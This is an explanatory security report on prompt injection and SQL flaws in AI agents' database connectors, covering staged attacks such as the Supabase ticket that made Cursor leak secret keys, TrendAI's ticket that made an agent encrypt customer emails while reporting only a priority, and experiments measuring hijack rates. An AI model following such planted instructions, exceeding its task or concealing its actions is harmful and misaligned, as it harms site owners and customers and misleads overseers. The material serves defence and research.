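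The repair was slow to reach users. The first release, on 19 November 2024, had the flaw, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fixed copy on 9 April. Anthropic corrected its code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but by August it had not released the corrected version on the sites where people install the software. The flawed package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week. An unknown share of these came from automated systems, which often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many databases were at risk.

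Amazon's PostgreSQL connector had a similar flaw a year later. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a way to bypass the connector's read-only check and run operating-system commands on the computer hosting the database, if the customer managed that computer themselves. An attacker without an account could do this by placing a crafted command in content that the connector would process while a legitimate user was working with it. In the shop example, a support ticket could carry the command, and the bug would extend the injection from the database to the whole server.

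AWS fixed this and a related flaw in version 1.1.7. According to AWS (2026), the strongest protection is to connect through a dedicated database role with only the privileges the connector needs, so that the database enforces those limits on any SQL it receives. AWS also warns against connecting as a superuser, a database account with unlimited rights, because it bypasses row-level security.

Other connectors had weaker checks. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one called mcp-database-server that did not properly enforce its read-only mode. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, examined a connector for the analytics database Apache Pinot and found that it checked only whether a query began with the word "SELECT". Outsiders who could reach the connector's address could query any table without logging in, and Akamai considered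 a full takeover of the database possible. StarTree, the connector's developer, added an optional sign-in, which limits who can reach the flaw but left the weak check in the code.

All of these developers tried to control queries by checking their text or wrapping them in other code. SQL has many ways to express a command, and a filter has to anticipate all of them. The database itself rejects writes from an account without write permission, however the query is phrased.

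### Supabase Studio

A dashboard for managing a database can have the same kinds of flaw as a connector. Developers use Supabase Studio, the browser-based dashboard for Supabase projects, to view tables and run queries with broad permissions. On 17 August 2026, Anthropic published two reports of SQL injection in Studio. Its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found both flaws in April by reading the source code.

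Studio takes some of its settings from the web address of the page. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P* describes a flaw in how it handles the filter that selects which rows of a table to show. For one form of filter value, Studio copied text from the address into a database command without escaping it (marking it as data). Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE* describes the same problem with the name of a schema, a group of tables. The code already had functions for escaping such values, and neighbouring parts of Studio used them.

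An attacker without access to the project could have put commands in a link and sent it to someone with access. The commands would have run if that person opened the link while logged in. With the schema flaw, the browser also saved the altered name, so the commands could run again on later visits. An agent working in the owner's logged-in browser would presumably trigger them too if it followed such a link from a support ticket.

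Supabase has fixed both flaws. It released the patch for the schema flaw on 15 April 2026 and the one for the filter flaw on 3 May. Anthropic's timelines list 4 May, after both patches, as the date it sent the reports to Supabase, and don't show whether Supabase had found the problems independently. Besides fixing the two faulty lines, the patches changed the functions that build database commands throughout Studio so that they use specially marked, escaped fragments instead of ordinary text, which makes the mistake harder to repeat. Anyone who runs their own copy of Studio has to install the newer version.

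The evidence for these two flaws is weaker than the evidence for the PostgreSQL server. Anthropic had not reproduced either flaw by running Studio. The model assigned the "high" severity rating itself, and Supabase gave none. The patches support the conclusion that the code was unsafe, but neither report includes a demonstrated attack.

### Surveys of source code

A handful of connectors is too few to show how common such flaws are among the thousands that owners can install, so several research groups have run scanners over many connectors at once. The scanners use static analysis, which means they examine the code without running it.

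*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews known threats and defences. Although its subtitle refers to automatic detection of vulnerabilities, it does not report a sample of servers or the share that had flaws.

For *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) downloaded 222 MCP servers written in Python from GitHub, a site where developers share code, in January 2026. They chose only projects that more than 100 users had marked with a star. They ran two general code scanners over all the servers and a third, built by Cisco for MCP servers, over some. At least one scanner reported a weakness in 191 of the 222, or 86%. Of the 15,962 findings, 30.4% were missing authorisation, 15.9% exposure of sensitive information, 15.3% missing authentication and 6.7% SQL injection.

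The 86% is the share of servers that triggered at least one alarm, and Kumar and colleagues do not measure how many alarms are false. They wrote 54 of the search rules with the help of a language model and refined them until they ran without errors, which does not show that the rules are correct. The most common finding is also hard to interpret. A server that runs only on the owner's laptop and has no public address may not need a login, but the study treats every program that connects to a server as untrusted. Whether the same code is dangerous therefore depends on how the server is installed.

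An audit's results depend heavily on the scanner. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares scanners on two sets of servers, one with known flaws and one without. Cisco's scanner uses a language model to judge tools by their descriptions. It raised false alarms because a legitimately powerful tool can sound dangerous, and it missed real flaws because they were in the code. The paper's own scanner, also called VIPER-MCP, traces outside input through the code and then runs the server to confirm suspected flaws. It raised no false alarms on the servers without known flaws, but it missed cases of SQL injection, the flaw that matters most in a database connector, because it does not yet check for it.

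*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October 2026, combined scanning with running the software and showed that the two can give very different results. It looked for connectors whose tools could be manipulated into reading files they shouldn't, such as a Git tool that returns a private SSH key. From 21,097 listings in nine directories, the survey selected 7,222 open-source servers that run locally. Of these, 4,806 started successfully and listed their tools, and the scan produced results for 4,292. It flagged 2,818 of those, or 66%.

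Huang and colleagues tested the suspected flaw in selected candidates. They planted a file of fake credentials outside the folder the tool was supposed to use, then asked the tool for that file. Next, they used a sandbox to restrict the tool to its proper files, checked that an ordinary request still worked, and repeated the attack to see whether it failed. These tests confirmed 150 cases. In 144 of them, a plain file path was enough, and the attacker did not need to hide the path inside a document that the tool would accept.

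These results don't give the share of servers that are vulnerable, because the 150 cases are individual tools, several of which may belong to one server, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed the test. They checked two of their classifiers against about 300 hand-labelled examples each. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1 of 95 harmless examples in one set and 7 of 155 in the other, false-positive rates of about 1% and 4.5%. These low rates suggest that the labels are fairly reliable, but attackers can't always exploit a correctly labelled weakness. The researchers also had to infer which files each tool was meant to reach, and they didn't measure how often they were wrong.

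Two of the flaws found were in Anthropic's own Git server, which lets an agent work with the version history of a project's code. One tool could create a repository, a folder that Git tracks, anywhere the user was allowed to write, including folders that held SSH keys. Other tools could then return the contents of the files in those folders. A second tool accepted files from outside the repository. Anthropic removed the first tool in September 2025. In January 2026 it fixed the second by passing the files to Git's own command-line program, which rejects outside paths. A site owner who publishes code through such a connector may keep the web server's SSH key on the same computer, and anyone who stole the key could log in to the server.

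Larger surveys exist, including one of 67,057 directory entries, but *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that they share a limit. Source code doesn't reveal how an owner has configured a server or which access controls operate when it runs, so finding that out requires testing live servers.

### Old errors in a new place

Web developers knew about most of these flaws, including forgotten permission checks, secrets on public pages and unescaped text in database commands, long before agents existed. Datadog Security Labs calls the PostgreSQL flaw a classic example of the errors in OWASP's list of common web weaknesses. Wang and colleagues explain that an MCP server that accepts requests over the web is built much like any other web application, so the same attacks apply to it.

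Two papers from 2026 catalogue confirmed flaws in MCP software. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* started with 119 CVE records that seemed to concern MCP and kept 24 after removing those that used the abbreviation for something else or failed other checks. Most of the 24 were high or critical in severity, and the main types were command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and remote code execution, all of which predate MCP. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* collected 53 flaws in 45 servers, concentrating on cases where outside input reaches a dangerous operation without a proper check.

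Injection ranks first in these catalogues, but Kumar and colleagues found missing authorisation most often, probably because the flaws were counted differently. A scanner reports every missing check it finds, including those on a private laptop, whereas a CVE record usually means a person thought the flaw worth reporting. On WordPress, where a connector has a public address and strangers can often register accounts, missing authorisation is the more serious problem.

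In an ordinary web application, the developer knows which fields strangers fill in and can check those. A connector, by contrast, gets its input from a model that may have just read a stranger's ticket, so any value in any call could come from an attacker. A developer who treats the agent as a trusted user will leave out checks that the usual security rules require.

The other change is that some connectors' main feature would be a flaw in an ordinary application. Datadog Security Labs notes that letting a user run any SQL is essentially SQL injection. Parameterised queries, the usual remedy, don't help because an agent that has to answer unforeseen questions about the shop's orders needs to write the command itself. The connector's developer can ensure that only one command runs at a time, but not that it is harmless. The limit on what the command can do therefore has to come from the database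 account, which the owner chooses when installing the connector.

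## Staged attacks through a site's own data

An attack through a support ticket can succeed even if the connector has no flaw. To test such an attack, researchers build a small system, submit text to it as a stranger could, and record what the agent does after reading it. A success shows that every step can work with the researchers' settings. The result applies more to a particular site the more closely its settings resemble theirs.

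### A support ticket and a table of secret keys

In July 2025, General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, demonstrated an attack on a support system built with Supabase. Customers opened tickets through a public form and could see the replies. The database that stored the tickets also had a private table, `integration_tokens`, that held secret keys for other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that three parties used the database, each through a different role.

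| Who | Database role | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Create their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Run any SQL on any table |

The agent was Cursor, an AI coding program, which the developer had connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The attacker submitted a ticket that contained instructions for Cursor. When the developer later asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket, it looked up the structure of the database, fetched the ticket's messages and ran two queries that the developer had not asked for. One read every row of the private table, and the other wrote those rows into the ticket's conversation as a new message. The attacker could then read the keys by reloading the page. According to Tansive's *Runtime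 Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, the attacker could afterward delete the message, removing the most visible trace of the theft.

Row-level security was active throughout. PostgreSQL, the database system that Supabase uses, applies row-level security rules according to the role that sends a query. The rules kept the attacker out of the private table, which is why the attacker needed the agent. A support worker who believed the ticket couldn't have carried out its instructions either, because the support role had no access to the table. But the agent used `service_role`, which bypasses the rules, so PostgreSQL ran both of its queries. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objected that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server had higher privileges in this case. The objection is correct in a narrow sense, since the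 rules still held for every role they covered, but they don't protect a developer whose agent uses a role they don't cover.

General Analysis built both the victim and the attack, but it used settings that a real owner might use. Supabase described the setup as a project with row-level security, the default MCP server and Cursor. It also conceded that many people who build software by instructing an AI have no separate test database and develop on the live one. The least realistic detail may be that the attacker's text named the private table, which a stranger would have to guess or discover, though an agent that can list the tables might find it from a vaguer description.

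A watchful developer could have stopped the attack, because Cursor normally asks the user to approve each tool call and the queries named a table that had nothing to do with reading a ticket. Neither Willison nor Pomerium mentions an approval step in the demonstration. Supabase recommends keeping approval on, but warns that users tire of it and that part of a query may be off screen.

Supabase was not the only product with this weakness. A few weeks earlier, the security company Cato had staged a similar attack on a connector from Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. Willison's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* describes the same sequence, except that the instructions run with the permissions of an employee who uses an AI feature on the ticket.

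### Supabase's reply

An engineer who worked on Supabase's MCP server responded to the criticism on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, saying that Supabase had made several changes a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only access by default, and the server wrapped every query result in a warning discouraging the model from following instructions in the data. Supabase also wrote automated tests to confirm that the attack failed even against weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5.

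According to the engineer, the published attacks stopped working after these changes. The engineer still called the changes mitigations and said that prompt injection was generally unsolved, so any database with private data remained at risk. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's procedure for reporting flaws or responded to the company's messages.

Passing those tests is good evidence that the warnings work against the attack texts Supabase tried, but attackers can write others. Other participants in the discussion focused on this problem. One compared the warnings to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript before running it, which they said has never worked. They suggested having one model session read the tickets and another run the queries, with ordinary code between them. Willison argued that a defence that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards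 of application security, because attackers can keep trying until they find the remaining 1%.

Another participant pointed out that a customer could put the instructions in the second line of a delivery address instead. Even if the shop's owner kept the agent away from tickets, asking it which orders are due to ship could expose it to the instructions.

In September 2025, Supabase said that its guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The company now advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data (a live site's data) and to use test databases or anonymised copies. It considered injection the main concern even in read-only mode, since the agent can still read and reveal private data. Read-only access would, however, have prevented the leak in this particular attack, because the agent could not have written the keys into the ticket.

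In May 2026, Supabase's documentation still told developers never to connect the server to production data. By November, it allowed them to connect a live project if the task required it, provided they limited the connection to that project, turned on read-only mode and offered the agent fewer tools. This read-only mode is stronger than the ones that auditors broke in other connectors, because the database enforces it. But it is optional, and the installation command on the documentation page does not include it.

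Supabase has also added a confirmation step for SQL that it classifies as destructive, but the step works only in AI applications that support it. Supabase warns in its documentation that it may miss some destructive commands. The step would probably not have interrupted the July 2025 attack, because reading a table and adding a message are not destructive.

### Trend Micro's Pandora agent

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro built an agent called Pandora to study what can go wrong when a model answers questions from a database. Sean Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes the four steps Pandora follows. A model classifies the question, a model writes an SQL query, the database runs it, and a model summarises the result. The data came from Chinook, a sample database that contains customers' own purchases along with employee records that customers should not see.

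In Park's first attack, the attacker could talk to the agent as a customer, so the attack did not need stored text. Pandora's instructions prohibited the model from using the employee table for customers. Park got the agent to reveal the table's name, but a direct request for its contents failed. Park then gave the model invented examples in which the restricted records seemed to belong to the customer, and it wrote the forbidden query. Nothing outside the model enforced the restriction. A database account without access to the employee table would have blocked the query.

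Next, Park hid instructions in a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery notes. When a customer service worker asked the agent for a customer's purchases, the results included the hidden instructions. Instead of summarising the results, the model emailed staff a fake notice from the company's IT department with a link to a malicious site. The attack depended on the agent being able to send email without a person reading it first, a feature the shop's owner might well want.

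The last attack used a search store, a collection of saved texts that the system searches by meaning. When a user asks about something, the system looks for a saved entry with a similar title and passes its content to the model. An attacker can submit an entry whose title resembles what other people are likely to ask about. One submission can affect many users, and deleting the original comment might not delete the saved copy.

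Park's article does not say how many attempts any of these attacks took. The attacks show that the designs Trend Micro chose are unsafe, but sites with other designs may not be vulnerable. For instance, the phishing attack in this form would not work on a site whose chatbot cannot send email.

### Customer records encrypted without malware

Trend Micro continued the work in 2026 under its TrendAI brand. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park (2026) uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which text from a stranger leads an agent to use its approved tools against its owner. The text can be a polite support ticket, which contains nothing for a firewall to block.

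TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* first tries this attack on the PostgreSQL server that Anthropic published, whose read-only protection Datadog Security Labs had shown to be faulty. TrendAI simulated a company whose agent reads tickets and answers them in comments that customers can see. In two tool calls, a ticket led the agent to escape the read-only transaction, read a table of login tokens and write them into the comments. The database account must have had permission to write for this to work, so the simulated company was relying on the connector to block writes when it could have blocked them in the database.

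Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, still offered a copy of the faulty server at the time. TrendAI reported it on 28 January 2026, and Docker confirmed the finding two days later and later removed the copy. Park argues from the copy's more than 100,000 downloads that the scenario is "not hypothetical" and that countless companies use the server with agents on live systems. Like the package downloads that Datadog counted, these downloads can't establish how many companies use it that way. There is much better evidence that the attack works than that many companies are exposed to it.

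In TrendAI's second case, a ticket acted much like ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's data so that its operators can demand money for the key. TrendAI had given OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, write access to a PostgreSQL database. A scheduled task regularly told the agent to read the newest ticket and assign it a priority, and nobody supervised the agent.

The attacker submitted a ticket through the public form. When the agent read the ticket, it switched on an encryption extension that comes with PostgreSQL and encrypted every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. It then assigned the ticket a priority as usual. Because its instructions were not to explain its database work, its closing message mentioned only the priority.

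In a real shop, customers could no longer log in with their email addresses, password resets would fail, and order confirmations would not arrive. The encryption ran inside the database (the example shop uses MySQL, which has built-in encryption functions), so a scanner would find no malicious file. The database's records would list the agent's account as responsible.

The attack required a database account that could install an extension and change every customer's email address, although the job only involved changing one column of the ticket table. The same ticket would have been harmless if the account had been limited to that column.

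TrendAI wrote seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably. ChatGPT refused at first, then helped draft them. The final version also worked on Claude Code, on an agent made with OpenAI's software kit, and with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so the problem is not limited to one product. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. TrendAI accepts that newer ones may refuse this wording, but expects attackers to find others.

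The damage may be reversible. TrendAI suggests searching PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, a running record of changes, for the attacker's passphrase. The log normally records the changed data rather than the text of commands, so it is more dependable to restore the database from a backup and replay the log up to the moment before the attack. Hosted services such as Amazon's usually keep several days of the log. On a server the owner runs, PostgreSQL does not archive the log by default, and a busy database can overwrite it within minutes or hours. An owner with only last night's backup would lose the changes made since then.

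### Passports and error logs

A stranger's text can also reach the agent inside an image. In TrendAI's third case, a customer uploads a photograph of a passport to prove their identity, software converts the image to text, and an agent copies the name, passport number and other details into a database. TrendAI hid instructions in the image. They named no tool or command, but the agent still looked up other customers' passports and wrote their details into a field of the attacker's record. The website then showed the record to the attacker for confirmation, and nobody else checked the agent's work.

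Row-level security would have helped here. The agent needs the passport table, so the site can't block its access entirely, but TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* points out that the database could restrict it to the current customer's row. A support agent never needs a table of login tokens, so it's simpler to give it no access to that table.

TrendAI also had agents write 200 texts for this attack and tried each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that fully or partly leaked data in response to at least one text. One partial leak was enough to count a vendor, so this result shows how widespread the weakness is but gives little indication of how often attacks succeed.

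Logs can also contain a stranger's text. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Tenet demonstrated an attack through Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker only has to send a request that Cloudflare blocks. Cloudflare logs the request along with its browser description, which the attacker can replace with any text. When the user asked the agent to review the errors, the agent treated this text as a security finding and changed the domain's DNS records as a repair, which sent web and email traffic to the attacker.

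The agent needed access to both the logs and Cloudflare's settings. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the six in TrendAI's ticket attack. Tenet found at least 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500, with a setup that might be susceptible. SC Media reports no attack on any of these organisations.

Tenet staged related attacks through Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from websites. Many sites publish the identifiers that allow a browser to send such reports, and Tenet found more than 2,700 for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Anyone can use one to file a false report. The false report included a suggested fix that led the agent to download and run a malicious package. In one test, Sentry's error-analysis agent repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which gave the fix more credibility,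 and Cursor then followed it.

### Ransom attacks on real databases

Criminals already hold databases to ransom without using malware, but in the recorded cases they got in by a simpler route than a support ticket. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes attacks on database servers that are open to the internet with a weak password or none. The attackers log in and use ordinary database commands to steal, encrypt or destroy the data.

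In a presentation for NDSS, a security research conference, van Liebergen analysed 131 database ransom attacks on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract intruders. The first attack came within 14 hours. The attackers guessed the password, listed the databases, deleted the data and left a note demanding bitcoin. They claimed to have kept a backup, but they had copied nothing, so a victim who paid would not have got the data back. A wider search found about 302,000 infections. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports on a five-year study of 65,907 exposed systems, 30,515 of which already contained a ransom or deletion note.

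These attacks make the damage in TrendAI's demonstration believable, since deleting a table through a hijacked agent would be even easier than encrypting a column. But criminals have little reason to bother with agents while so many databases can be opened by guessing a password. An owner whose database accepts no outside connections is safe from those attacks but may still be exposed through an agent that reads tickets.

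Trend Micro describes a real ransom case, JADEPUFFER, in which the criminals' own AI agent ran the intrusion. The operation has been called the first agentic ransomware, but the attackers did not get in through the victim's agent.

Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through its MCP server, and TrendAI's series names no site that criminals attacked in the way it demonstrates. But an owner might not recognise such an attack, because the database would record permitted commands from the agent's usual account, with nothing to connect them to a ticket. TrendAI therefore recommends logging each tool call with the text that prompted it, and warns that MCP servers may not do this unless the owner sets it up.

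## Controlled experiments on agents that query databases

Staged attacks show only that an attack can work. To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers run a fixed set of them against several agents under the same conditions and count the successes. They can then compare, for example, two models, or an agent that runs its code in isolation with one that doesn't. The success rates apply only to the attacks and systems tested, and may be higher or lower for a shop that uses other software or faces a more patient attacker.

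### A chatbot that writes SQL

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research and introduced the name "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks in which a visitor's words lead a model to write a harmful database query. The researchers built a job-listings site with a chatbot based on LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. Like Trend Micro's later Pandora agent, the chatbot used a model to write an SQL query for each question and then turn the results into an answer. Its database account could read and change every table.

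Pedro and colleagues ran each of seven attacks 30 times against GPT-3.5. With LangChain's standard instructions, a visitor could delete the table of users by asking. They then added rules that the model must never change data and must show users only their own records. A plain request to ignore the rules failed. But the model deleted the table in all 30 runs when the visitor's message imitated the record of an earlier, successful deletion. It also revealed another user's data when the visitor claimed to be that user.

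Two more attacks used text stored in the database. One job description told the model to answer that there were no jobs. This worked every time when the chatbot could run only one query per question, and 60% of the time when it could run several. Another description led the chatbot to change a different user's email address and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. On most sites, whoever controls the email address can reset the password and take over the account.

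Pedro and colleagues' 30 runs used a setting that makes the model's output nearly the same each time, so the 30 successes show that one text works reliably, not that most texts would. The choice of model already mattered in 2023, when they could not reproduce the email attack on GPT-4. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that similar techniques failed on newer models in April 2026. The researchers did not try to improve the techniques, so the result shows only that the old wording has stopped working.

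### Six data agents and 350 attacks

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest experiment on agents with databases. It tested six data agents, which answer questions about an organisation's data by writing and running their own SQL queries and Python code. The shop's owner might ask one why sales fell in March. Four of the agents are open source (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA), and two are commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery).

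The experiment assumes two kinds of attacker. An outsider contributes data, perhaps as a supplier or web editor, and plants text in a field or file for the agent to read later. An insider has permission to use the agent and writes the prompts, often over many turns. Neither can alter the model, the agent's code, its rules or the database software. In the shop, anyone who submits a ticket is in the outsider's position, and a visitor talking to a public chatbot is roughly in the insider's.

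Wang and colleagues devised 14 attack techniques. Six of them are hijacks, which make the agent do something its rules forbid:

- **Planted SQL.** The outsider stores a piece of SQL in a field, and the model copies it into its next query.
- **Planted code.** The same happens with Python code or a server command.
- **Forged permission.** A stored note says that the current user has wider access than they do, and the model accepts it.
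- **Long session.** The insider makes many harmless requests until the results crowd the rules out of the model's attention, then asks for something forbidden.
- **Combined queries.** The insider asks several permitted questions whose answers together reveal a secret.
- **One broad request.** The insider sets a general goal, and the agent works out the combination by itself.

Database permissions can't easily stop someone from combining allowed queries to work out data they may not see. Suppose an employee may see total sales by town but not individual orders. The employee asks for the total across all towns, then for the total without one village where the shop has a single customer. Both queries are allowed, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals what that customer spent.

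The remaining eight techniques make an agent report false figures or waste computing time. Some worked on the commercial services in 80% or more of tests, but none of the eight gives the attacker control of anything.

For each technique, Wang and colleagues had a language model write five templates and fill them with real table and column names from five databases. That produced 25 attacks per technique and 350 in all, which they finalized before running any. They ran the full set on every system except BigQuery, which handles only SQL and so received 275. They then ran all 350 on DB-GPT three more times, each time with a different model, for a total of 3,075 tests.

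The success rate is the share of tests in which an attack achieved its goal. A hijack counts as a success if it has any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply. Because a success could mean revealing a forbidden row in one answer or running a command on the server, Wang and colleagues also graded how far each effect spread.

### How far the hijacks spread

The scale has five levels. At the first, the attack has no effect. At the second, it affects only one reply, and at the third, the effect lasts for the rest of the session because the agent has changed its plan or memory. At the fourth, the attack affects the container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes) or sandbox where the agent runs its code. At the fifth, it reaches the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's working folder. Each open-source system went through 150 hijack tests.

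| System | No effect | One reply | Rest of session | Container or sandbox | Host, network or other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 76.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| DeepAnalyze | 76.7% | 3.3% | 17.3% | 0% | 2.7% |
| LAMBDA | 63.3% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| DB-GPT | 59.3% | 10.7% | 18.7% | 11.3% | 0% |

DB-GPT was the only system in the table that ran its code in a container, and the only one where no attack reached the host. Yet it had the highest hijacking rate of the four, with planted code working in 17 of 25 tests. The 11.3% in the table is also 17 tests, presumably the same ones. The container confined the effects of planted code but did not make the model ignore it. For a shop, a container would protect the server's other files, but not the orders if the code inside could still use the database login.

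DataInterpreter looks fairly safe in the first column, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its limitations. It often failed to connect its task to the database, so it never read the planted text. When it did connect, the consequences could be serious, and it had the highest share of host-level effects, 14 of 150. Fixing the connection problem would probably make the agent both more useful and more dangerous.

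The other two agents, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA, had different weaknesses. DeepAnalyze runs the code it generates inside its own process, without isolation, and uses a small model with weaker safety training. LAMBDA inspects the code in a second step before sending the answer, but it checks whether the code works, not whether it is harmful.

Some of the effects at the highest level were cron jobs that kept repeating the attacker's actions. In the shop's hosting account, such a job would keep running after the owner disconnected the agent. This level also includes reaching the network or a file in the wrong folder, so the percentages don't show how often an attacker could have taken over the machine. The percentages are based on only 4, 7 and 14 tests, too few to rank the three systems reliably.

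### Other models and commercial services

To see whether the hijacks succeeded because of the model, Wang and colleagues kept DB-GPT and its container the same and replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with three other models in turn. The table gives the success rate of each hijack technique, along with the results for the two commercial services, which they tested in May 2026. Each percentage comes from 25 tests.

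| Technique | DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Sonnet 4.6 | With GPT-5.2 | With Gemini 3 Flash | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL | 24% | 44% | 48% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Planted code | 68% | 48% | 16% | 44% | 0% | Not tested |
| Long session | 44% | 12% | 12% | 28% | 0% | 24% |
| Forged permission | 24% | 0% | 16% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined queries | 44% | 16% | 28% | 32% | 0% | 12% |
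| One broad request | 40% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

Changing the model roughly halved the number of successful hijacks, from 61 of 150 with DeepSeek to between 32 and 34 with the others. But planted SQL, the technique closest to a malicious support ticket, worked about twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as with DeepSeek (11 or 12 successes against 6). The exact ratio is uncertain because each technique was tested only 25 times. There is no sign that a stronger model solves the problem. All of these models have since had successors.

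Databricks resisted hijacking better than BigQuery, with one successful attack in 150 tests compared with 18 in 125. In many of the failed attempts, the Databricks agent cited the policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in the model's context throughout a session. They tested both services from the outside, so they can't tell how much of the resistance came from the instructions, the model or the services' access controls. They also couldn't see how far the successful attacks spread.

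All of these tests used sample databases from a benchmark (a standard collection of test tasks), covering subjects such as finance and online retail. The databases use SQLite, which has no user accounts. A real shop can give the agent a database account with restricted rights, but the tests on the open-source systems do not measure how many attacks that would stop.

A data agent also has different tools from an agent that runs a website. It can execute Python, which many WordPress connectors don't offer, so the share of attacks that reached the host may overstate the danger for a shop whose agent only has tools for prices and tickets. But it has no tool for installing plugins or creating Administrators, so the experiment leaves out the shortest routes to control of a WordPress site.

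### When an application trusts the model's output

Data agents are designed to run their own queries and code. Other web applications can accidentally give a model similar power by passing its output to another component without checking it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian trace this pattern through several familiar web flaws. They conclude that the model usually carries a stranger's text past the point where a developer would normally have checked it, rather than creating the flaw itself.

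SQL injection is one example, as Pedro and colleagues' chatbot shows. Another is script injection, in which a page displays a stranger's text in a way that makes the browser run it as JavaScript. In a demonstration against the chatbot DeepSeek, the attacker asked the model to decode an encoded script. The chat page then inserted the decoded script into the page, where it could read the user's login token. The same could happen in the shop if a dashboard shows the agent's summary of a ticket without escaping it. The script could then use an Administrator's rights, as an Editor's script can.

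Model output can also become a command on the server. Some applications pass a model's reply to a template engine, a program that fills in blanks in a page, and the engine runs any expression the reply contains. A connector for Amazon's cloud services had a related flaw, CVE-2025-5277. Its tool for running Amazon's command-line program accepted further commands after the intended one. An outsider without access to the connector could hide an instruction in a project file, and the model would add the extra command when its owner asked for something harmless. In each case, the receiving component should check the model's output as it would check a form submitted by a visitor.

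In the simplest case, an online retailer's chatbot looked up any order number a customer typed, without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and a tester obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking the chatbot for them. The model hardly mattered, since any form connected to the same function would have leaked the same data.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tested server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker get a server to send requests to places that only the server can reach. They built TicketOracle, a site that answers questions about concerts. Its agent had a single tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. The site also had an administration service that could list and delete users. The service required no login because only programs on the same machine could connect to it. The agent's tool ran on that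 machine, so it could connect too.

The researchers ran the chatbot on seven models and asked each to fetch addresses on the administration service, using four kinds of request ten times each. Llama 3.3 complied in all 40 attempts, DeepSeek R1 in 37, Qwen3 Coder in 36, Gemini 3 Pro in 17 and GPT-oss in 13. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions, with an order to refuse all others, and all of these direct attacks failed.

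The list worked less consistently against a stored attack. The attacker planted a concert review claiming that the site had extended the list to include the administration service, and an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert. Llama followed the review in 6 of 10 attempts without the list in its instructions and in all 10 with it, perhaps because a false update to a list is more convincing to a model that has been given one. GPT-oss followed the review in 5 attempts without the list and in none with it. The other five models never followed the review.

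The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and its first refusal or compliance may have influenced the rest. The exact numbers are therefore less reliable than the conclusion about design. Whether the attack worked depended on the model, but it was possible only because the tool could fetch any address and the administration service trusted every program on the machine.

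### Success rates for current models

Larger experiments measure how often newer models follow planted instructions, though few focus on databases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They planted instructions in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as reviews and messages. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer.

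Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers would have to guess. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could well succeed more than 8.5% of the time on a given model.

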